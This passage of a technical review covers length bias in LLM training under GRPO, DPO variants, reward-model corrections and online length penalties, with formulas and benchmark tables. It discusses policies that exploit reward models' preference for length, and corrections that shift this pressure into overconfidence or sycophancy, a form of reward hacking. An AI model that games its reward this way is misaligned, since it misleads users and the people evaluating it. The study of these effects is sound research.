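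An answer checker can affect length indirectly, because the policy learns to write more if longer answers are more often correct. Liu, Yin and colleagues saw the same model's answers get longer when the training data included hard mathematics problems and shorter when it did not. Length limits matter too, because a checker usually marks a cut-off answer as wrong even if its reasoning is sound. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that ignoring cut-off answers during training raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 30% to 36%.

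### GRPO's division by answer length

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a version of PPO without the extra network. For a group of $G$ answers to the same question with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Leaving out the KL penalty and a limit on the size of updates, GRPO maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|} \sum_{t} \rho_{i,t},$$

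where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage.

Suppose two of four answers are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so each token in the long answer is penalised a tenth as much.

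In each answer, GRPO's token weights add up to −1. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the exact gradient of the expected reward gives every token a weight of −1. Relative to that gradient, GRPO penalises the short answer ten times as heavily as the long one. For correct answers, dividing by length favours short answers, because their tokens get a larger boost.

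These two effects need not add up to longer answers overall. Suppose each update changes an answer's log probability in proportion to its advantage divided by its length. Because advantages average zero, the average length then changes in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{A}{|y|},\, |y|\right) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[|y|\big]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A}{|y|}\right].$$

This is positive only if $1/|y|$ is larger on average for wrong answers than for correct ones, which usually means that the wrong answers are shorter. However, the average length of wrong answers always rises unless they are all equally long, and the average length of correct answers falls.

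When wrong answers are longer, dividing each answer by its own length mainly weakens a pressure towards shorter text. If the two correct answers in the example have 100 and 400 tokens, the group's mean length is 400, and dividing every answer by 400 would shorten the average answer two and a half times as fast as dividing each by its own length. A real model can't adjust each answer separately, so a habit it picks up from long wrong answers may also spread to correct ones.

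The division can even reduce accuracy, as Schwab (2026) proves with a small example in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*. The policy has three possible answers:

| | Probability | Length | Reward minus average | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 |
| Correct, short | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct, long | 80% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

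The policy's average for the last column is 0.0099. The long correct answer falls below it, so training pushes that answer down along with the wrong one. Because the policy gives the long correct answer so often, training pushes it down harder than the wrong one, and the chance of a wrong answer rises. With these probabilities, the reversal requires one correct answer to be at least 33 times as long as the other. In a separate simulation, training with the division lost reward at first but later overtook training without it.

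### Dr. GRPO

The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers saw this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's loss may have caused some of the growth. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the answer's length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

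The comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, mathematics questions and an answer checker. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward improved. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was no lower. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

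*R²PO* (2026) reports a small effect in the predicted direction. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The test used only 100 questions, so the difference could be noise.

The problem also occurs in PPO implementations, not just in GRPO. PPO's formula adds up the token terms without dividing by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text fills a context of the same size and the divisor is constant. However, removing the division makes gradients noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

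### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* takes one average over all the tokens in a group, so every token in the group counts equally:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i} |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \rho_{i,t}\, A_i$$

Its developers noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO's loss penalised too weakly. They also wanted the policy to learn more from good long answers. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the change raised AIME accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but they report more stable training and healthier growth in length.

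*DAPO* and Dr. GRPO weight tokens in the same proportions within a group, but not between groups. *DAPO*'s divisor grows with the total length of a group's answers, so each token counts for less when the question has long answers.

Equal weight per token gives long answers more total weight. The table shows each answer's share of the group's weight in the earlier example, ignoring signs. The last row shows a compromise proposed in *Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is to average over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers.

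| | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer (GRPO) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Average over all tokens (*DAPO*) | 6% | 25% | 6% | 63% |
| Balanced average | 10% | 40% | 5% | 45% |

Wrong answers make up 69% of the weight under *DAPO*. Zeng and colleagues call this a bias, although the exact gradient also gives long answers more total weight. Their practical concern that a few very long failures can dominate an update is more convincing. *EviRover* (2026) makes the same point about agents, whose failed attempts can involve many extra searches and repeated steps.

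Zeng and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems. These are average accuracies on six benchmarks at the end of training:

| | GRPO's average | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

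The balanced version finished first in three of the four settings, but its lead exceeded 0.3 points in only one. Zeng and colleagues suggest that averaging over all tokens works better when lengths vary widely, and that GRPO's average works better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Results from two models are weak evidence for such a rule.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides some support for the first half of this claim. GRPO's average was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the standard deviation of answer lengths for the same question was 1.10 times their mean, but stable on a model where this ratio was 0.45.

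### Length-unbiased objectives for whole answers

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 relative of GRPO, uses one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer. The exponent brings back a factor of $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient, so GSPO has the same length problem as GRPO. Yet when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each method under otherwise identical conditions, the model's answers became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They attribute this to GSPO's limit on update size, which discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining updates come mostly from correct answers, where dividing by length favours shorter answers.

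The LUSPO correction multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division by length. On a 7-billion-parameter text model, it raised average answer length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3%. On a 30-billion-parameter model, answers grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and average accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 68.0% to 80.0%. Removing the division lengthened answers here, whereas in Dr. GRPO it restrained their growth.

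LUSPO still uses the exponent to calculate the ratio. If every token becomes 1% more probable, $s_i$ is 1.01 for any length, but the whole answer becomes 2.7 times as probable at 100 tokens and about 21,000 times as probable at 1,000. *VESPO* (2026) argues that GSPO's ratio cannot distinguish a moderate change in a short answer from a drastic one in a long answer, and avoids length normalisation.

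### Normalising a reward and normalising a loss

SimPO also divides by length, and removing the division made its models write long, repetitive text. Its update explains why the same operation can have opposite effects. For one preference pair, it is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - r(y_w) + r(y_l)\big)\left[\frac{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right],$$

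where $r$ is the averaged reward and $\gamma$ the target margin. Length enters in two places. In the brackets, it sets the weight of each token, as in GRPO. Inside $\sigma$, it affects the comparison between the two answers, which determines how much the pair counts.

A summed reward, as in CPO, gives nearly all the weight to pairs with a longer winner. Averaging the reward weights pairs with longer and shorter winners more equally, and this correction curbs length in SimPO.

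GRPO calculates advantages from the scores of a checker or reward model, so it has no comparison of log probabilities for length normalisation to correct. Dividing by length changes only the weight of each token, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than one in a short wrong answer. SimPO also penalises each token less in long rejected responses, but in offline training the policy does not keep adding new ones to the data.

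DisCO, an online method that Nohara and colleagues describe, scores the policy's own answers by their average log probability and raises the scores of correct answers relative to wrong ones. A variant that gives extra weight to short correct answers was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as GRPO was, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. An averaged reward can therefore cause the same problem as GRPO when used in online training.

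### Useful reasoning and padding

A longer answer may contain extra reasoning that helps to solve a problem, so growth in length alone is not evidence of a flaw. Comparing accuracy at different lengths is more informative. Nohara and colleagues trained families of policies that differed mainly in how strongly training discouraged length. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer but 19.5% with more than 12,000. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens for a smaller model produced the same pattern, so truncation does not seem to explain it.

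Some of the extra tokens were useful, however. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. It was correct on more problems as length increased, even where average accuracy had levelled off or fallen. With longer reasoning, individual attempts differed from the most common answer more often. A developer who takes a majority vote may therefore benefit from lengths that would be wasteful for a single attempt.

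The effect of length also depends on question difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), length made little difference on questions that Qwen3 models almost always or almost never solved. On questions they solved 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of correct answers. When He and colleagues rewarded length directly, answers grew longer, but the later growth coincided with the models repeating the same steps more often.

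*Cliff* (2026) shows both useful and wasteful growth in answer length in one set of runs. The method finds the first mistake in a wrong answer and treats the steps before it more leniently than those after it. Compared with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised average accuracy on mathematics from 61.7% to 65.7%, while answers grew from 1,279 to 1,506 tokens. Giving the steps before the mistake a strong positive reward increased length to 1,959 tokens, but accuracy fell to 64.0%. The paper suggests that this reward gave the policy an incentive to stretch out the correct part of an answer before reaching the difficult step.

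## Methods that reduce length bias and what they cost

Developers can reduce length bias by changing the DPO objective, how the loss adds up tokens, the preference data, the reward model, or the rewards for online training. Most of these methods produce shorter answers than uncorrected training. They differ in how much useful detail they remove, how much tuning they need, and whether the policy develops some other undesirable behaviour in place of excess length.

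### A length penalty in the DPO objective

R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, charges the policy a fixed price $\alpha$ for every token. With the prompt left out of the notation, the RLHF objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalised reward takes the place of $r(y)$ in the exact solution:

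$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - \alpha |y|}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for $r(y)$, which is still the reward that explains the raters' choices, gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z + \alpha |y|.$$

As in DPO, $Z$ cancels when one takes the difference between two answers. The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right].$$

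The length term has a plus sign even though the objective subtracts length. When the winner is longer, the term accounts for part of the preference by length alone, so the policy has less of it to fit. The term also changes the weight of each pair in training. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73.

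Park and colleagues describe R-DPO's length term as a learning rate for each example, but it also changes the reward gap at which training on a pair would settle. If 73% of raters prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1 under DPO and zero under R-DPO. The bias parameter in Ferrara and colleagues' method has the same form, but training estimates it, so the developer does not have to choose it.

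At the same beta, R-DPO produced much shorter answers than DPO. Its win rate was slightly higher on HH and slightly lower on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gains of 15 to 20% at equal length mentioned earlier are partly due to the smaller beta in the R-DPO runs, which was usable because the penalty kept answers short. At the end of the two-epoch run on HH, R-DPO also had the higher win rate, with under 40% of DPO's KL divergence and answers almost half as long. All of these runs used a single 2.8-billion-parameter model.

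The penalty matters more when DPO runs in rounds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues left it out of the first round and then set it to 0.02 per token. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters through three rounds, compared with 5,600 without the penalty, and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5% instead of 45.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round but fell to 65.8% after the third. The fall coincided with the penalty, but the later rounds also switched to training on the policy's own answers, and there are no GSM8K results for unpenalised training to separate the two causes.

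### Changing how DPO counts tokens

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, uses the same number of tokens from each answer in a pair. If the winner has 200 tokens and the loser 100, it draws 100 of the winner's tokens at random and compares the sum of their log ratios with the loser's full sum. In the earlier example, where the winner's log ratio per token was always 0.04 above the loser's, DPO's reward gap ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on which answer was longer. With SamPO, the expected gap is 0.4 in every case.

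Another method averages each answer's log ratios and multiplies both averages by the mean length of the pair. Lu and colleagues tried this but preferred sampling because they argued that averaging removes the variation between tokens. On Tülu 2 13B, averaging gave shorter answers than sampling (283 tokens against 339) but a lower length-controlled win rate (14.5% against 17.6%). DPO's figures were 372 tokens and 15.0%.

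On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO cut answers from DPO's 422 tokens to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 32.0%. On HH, it cut answers from 250 tokens to 113 and raised the win rate against the starting model from 74.5% to 82.8%. SamPO also won more often than DPO on TL;DR, although its summaries were longer.

Lu and colleagues' human evaluation supports the gain in quality at a larger scale. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model on about 480,000 preference samples, and 30 annotators marked its answers as acceptable or not. On average across reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play, the annotators accepted 78.2% of answers with SamPO and 72.0% with DPO. The largest improvement was in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%.

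LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, keeps every token but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter answer. If $m$ is that length, it replaces an answer's log probability with

$$\sum_{t \le m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \eta \sum_{t > m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a value of 0 ignores the extra tokens. At 0.5, a 200-token answer paired with a 100-token one counts as if it had 150.

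Liu, Bai and colleagues compared these methods on six models. Each cell shows the average response length on AlpacaEval, in tokens, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

| | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 220, 6.6% | 266, 6.7% | 198, 7.6% | 259, 8.8% | 208, 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452, 23.5% | 487, 25.5% | 461, 26.3% | 484, 26.1% | 449, 28.2% |
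| Llama 3 8B Base | 167, 8.4% | 235, 12.6% | 155, 12.2% | 200, 14.6% | 144, 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326, 38.3% | 393, 40.2% | 318, 41.1% | 368, 40.8% | 308, 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 173, 7.6% | 204, 10.2% | 168, 8.8% | 187, 10.9% | 155, 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373, 34.1% | 437, 35.6% | 365, 38.9% | 399, 37.1% | 356, 40.9% |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in every row, with answers 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. It also had the best MT-Bench scores. But the researchers tried ten values of $\eta$ for LD-DPO and only one penalty for R-DPO, 0.05 per token. At that penalty, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer would start with a weight of 0.007, so the policy would learn almost nothing from it. This may be why R-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's in five of the six settings, and why its MT-Bench score was below DPO's in five of them.

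The best $\eta$ was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct, and somewhat lower for the base models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering $\eta$ from 1 to 0.5 made answers shorter and better. Below 0.5, length fell only a little further and quality declined. The later part of a long answer evidently contributes to its quality, and developers have to find out by trial how much of it to keep.

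Some corrections make answers far too short. When Lu and colleagues trained a model with SimPO on HH, its answers averaged 14.8 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, but the SimPO model replied only "Sure!". The GPT-4 judge still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the starting model's 78.9% of the time, so the win rate alone would have hidden the problem. On TL;DR, where the SimPO model's summaries sometimes left out the subject of a sentence, its win rate was only 33.3%.

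### Length limits in the training prompts

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) observes that many prompts do not imply a particular length. A request for information about a tennis player, for example, could call for two sentences or several pages. The paper's method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), adds word limits to existing preference pairs and trains the policy to follow them.

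Suppose the winner has 120 words and the loser 60. LIFT creates two new pairs from this one. The first adds a limit of 130 words, which both answers satisfy, so the order stays the same. The second adds a random limit between 60 and 120 words, so the original winner breaks the limit and becomes the loser. If the original winner is the shorter answer, LIFT also creates two pairs, but neither reverses the order. LIFT skips pairs whose lengths differ by less than ten words.

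The researchers made 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 existing ones and trained with DPO on both sets. They tested the models on 802 AlpacaEval instructions, with a limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Any answer over the limit lost automatically. Two leading models of early 2024 often exceeded it, GPT-4 Turbo 49% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%, but Llama 3 8B Instruct did so only 7% of the time. LIFT models exceeded the limit less than 10% of the time in tests where ordinary DPO models did so nearly 100% of the time. R-DPO could not control length precisely, as expected of a method that applies the same fixed penalty to every prompt.

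LIFT avoids setting one correct length for all answers, but it relies on the prompt stating a limit. The original pairs stay in the training data with their usual preference for longer answers, so there is little reason to expect shorter answers to prompts without a limit. The reversed pairs also teach the policy to prefer a worse answer that fits the limit over a better one that is slightly too long. That is right for a strict limit but probably not for a rough request to keep things short.

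### Correcting the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). Their sum has to predict the preferences in the usual way, and a second loss pushes length into the output meant for it:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with length. Online training then uses only the quality output.

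*ODIN* compares methods by the best score each achieves at a given answer length, to avoid relying on a judge that may favour length. On this measure, its method did better than a standard reward model combined with reward clipping and a length penalty, even though the standard model had a larger search over settings. A stronger KL penalty limited length but lowered the score. Clipping the reward helped only at well-chosen thresholds, and a length penalty helped less than the ODIN method did. The paper found no simple rule for tuning these settings.

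Removing all correlation between reward and length also removes any part of that correlation that reflects real quality. In Bu and colleagues' tests on WebGPT, giving the reward model a separate output for length reduced its accuracy by more than four points, which suggests that this happens in practice.

Fein and colleagues correct reward models after training. They take the model's internal representation of padded correct answers and of concise correct answers to the same questions, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. For each new answer with representation $h$, they remove the component along this direction before the model computes its score:

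$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\, p$$

This method needs little data and no retraining, and it corrects both reward models that favour long answers and those that penalise them. On RewardBench2, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model. It rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork Llama 8B, which had been penalising verbose correct answers.

In a more practical test, Fein and colleagues had each of five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. They built a new direction from AlpacaEval data for this test, since one derived from school mathematics may not suit open-ended chat. With the length correction, the average magnitude of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the chosen answers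 rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant loss because it is within five points, but that margin is as wide as the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. The method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, because removing harmful agreement also removed helpful agreement.

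### Length penalties in online rewards

In online training, the simplest way to reduce length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token in the answer. He et al. tried this on mathematics problems with the reward $c - |y|/L$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $L$ is the maximum length. Answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first became shorter with no loss of accuracy. Later they grew longer again, mainly because the wrong answers got longer. The researchers conjecture that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution.

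Their alternative, CARE, decides question by question whether to reward or penalise length. It samples 16 answers, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is then

$$c + d\,\frac{|y|}{L},$$

where $d$ is −1 if the shorter half was more accurate, +1 if the longer half was, and 0 if they were equal. Suppose six of the shorter answers and three of the longer ones are correct, and $L$ is 6,144 tokens. A correct answer of 600 tokens earns 0.90 and one of 3,072 tokens earns 0.50. The length term never exceeds 1, so a correct answer cannot score lower than a wrong one.

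These are average accuracies and lengths in tokens on four mathematics benchmarks:

| | Before | GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 | 41.2%, 9,049 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

Most of the 37% reduction in length that He and colleagues emphasise for the 4-billion-parameter model comes from GRPO alone. Compared with GRPO, CARE reduces length by 8% to 11%. It was also more accurate than two methods that adjust length to the difficulty of the question. One of them, DAST, was less accurate than plain GRPO at every model size.

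The method needs enough answers per question. When the researchers recomputed $d$ from four of the 16 answers, it matched the original direction, where there was one, only about half the time. With eight answers, it matched about 74% of the time.

Open-ended chat has no answer checker, and a learned reward model can quickly push length up. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on such a reward, and the average answer on Arena-Hard doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's own method, GR³, which rescales rewards relative to the other answers in the group, answers grew at first but then shrank to 1,178 tokens, while the Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A gain this large with almost no extra length is hard to attribute to a judge's preference for long answers.

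### Does suppressing one bias strengthen another?

A policy trained to write less may raise its reward in some other undesirable way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *Reward Bias Substitution* with proofs, a training experiment and a survey of earlier methods. Their main example is confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty strengthens the incentive to drop caveats.

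A typical correction uses regression on a fixed set of test answers to estimate how much the reward depends on length, confidence and other features, then subtracts the part due to length. On those test answers, the corrected reward's dependence on length is exactly zero and its dependence on everything else is unchanged. But the policy optimises the reward on its own answers, where the features may be related to one another differently.

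A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, and the reward adds one unit for each standard deviation of either. At a beta of 1, the optimal policy shifts the two averages by these numbers of standard deviations:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Original reward | Length removed from reward |
|---|---|---|
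| −0.5 | Length +0.5, confidence +0.5 | Length −0.5, confidence +1 |
| 0 | Length +1, confidence +1 | Length 0, confidence +1 |
| +0.5 | Length +1.5, confidence +1.5 | Length +0.5, confidence +1 |

If longer answers tend to be less confident, length bias lowers confidence, and removing the bias doubles the rise in confidence. Removing it reduces both length and confidence if longer answers tend to be more confident.

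Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained before and after it:

| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add another category for corrections whose outcome depends on which test answers the developer used. They then prove that no score computed from a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer. To prove this, they construct four reference models for which the reward, the correction and every test score are identical, but the trained policies fall into four different categories.

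A second theorem is that measuring true quality and the other biases on the trained policies is enough to distinguish the categories. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, measurements of true quality are seldom available.

The training experiment used GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a Skywork reward model and penalties of 0, 4 and 8 reward units per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs. As the penalty rose to its maximum, these averages changed:

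| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that the damage came from pressure moving to confidence. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, and a strong penalty could harm free-form answers in other ways, for example by making the model less likely to reason before it answers. The result still fits the definition of harmful substitution, which requires only that another bias changes and quality falls.

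Lamparth and colleagues also looked at sycophancy in 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users considered at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

They retested two published corrections by having five reward models choose the best of several answers. The first, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average magnitude of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The second, by Fein and colleagues,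 did better and still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to confirm success. Quality fell for five methods in at least one setting, counting the two retests. For another twelve, the papers showed that the trained policy had improved but did not report the effect on other biases. These missing measurements do not show that substitution occurred, and the survey does not estimate how common it is.

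Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two reference models, either in a short training run or by using the reward to choose the best of several answers. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in these tests. They also advise reporting how the correction changed the scale of the reward, because shrinking all rewards has the same effect as raising beta. The tests can rule out one bias replacing another only among the biases that the developer thought to measure.

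### The methods compared

The results in this table come from different models and benchmarks, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable. Each change is measured against the same training without the correction, unless the table lists another baseline.

| Method | Where it acts | Length | Quality | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | DPO objective | Almost half of DPO's on HH | Up to 15–20% higher win rate at equal length | Answers shorter than the starting model's when the penalty is large |
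| R-DPO in rounds | DPO objective | 2,000 characters instead of 5,600 | Length-controlled win rate 50.5% instead of 45.5% | GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.0% to 65.8%, cause unclear |
| SamPO | Token sum | 9–11% shorter on UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate up 2.6 to 8.8 points | Longer answers than DPO on TL;DR |
| LD-DPO | Token sum | 8–39% shorter | Length-controlled win rate up 1.9 to 5.3 points | Loses quality if the discount is too strong, and the best value varies by model |
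| LIFT | Training prompts | Under 10% of answers over the limit | Higher win rate when prompts set a limit | Needs a stated limit |
| *ODIN* | Reward model | Compared at equal length | Higher score than a tuned standard reward model | Can discard useful length |
| Removing a verbosity direction | Reward model | Correlation with reward down from 0.10 to 0.04 | Length-controlled win rate up for four of five reward models | Does not work for sycophancy |
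| Fixed penalty per token | Online reward | 204 to 170 tokens | TriviaQA accuracy down from 56% to 41% | Overconfidence, and renewed growth in length in He and colleagues' runs |
| CARE | Online reward | 8–11% shorter than GRPO | Accuracy up 1.0 to 2.6 points | Unreliable with few answers per question |
| GR³ | Online reward | 1,178 tokens instead of 2,343 | Arena-Hard score up from 77.2 before training to 92.8 | None known |
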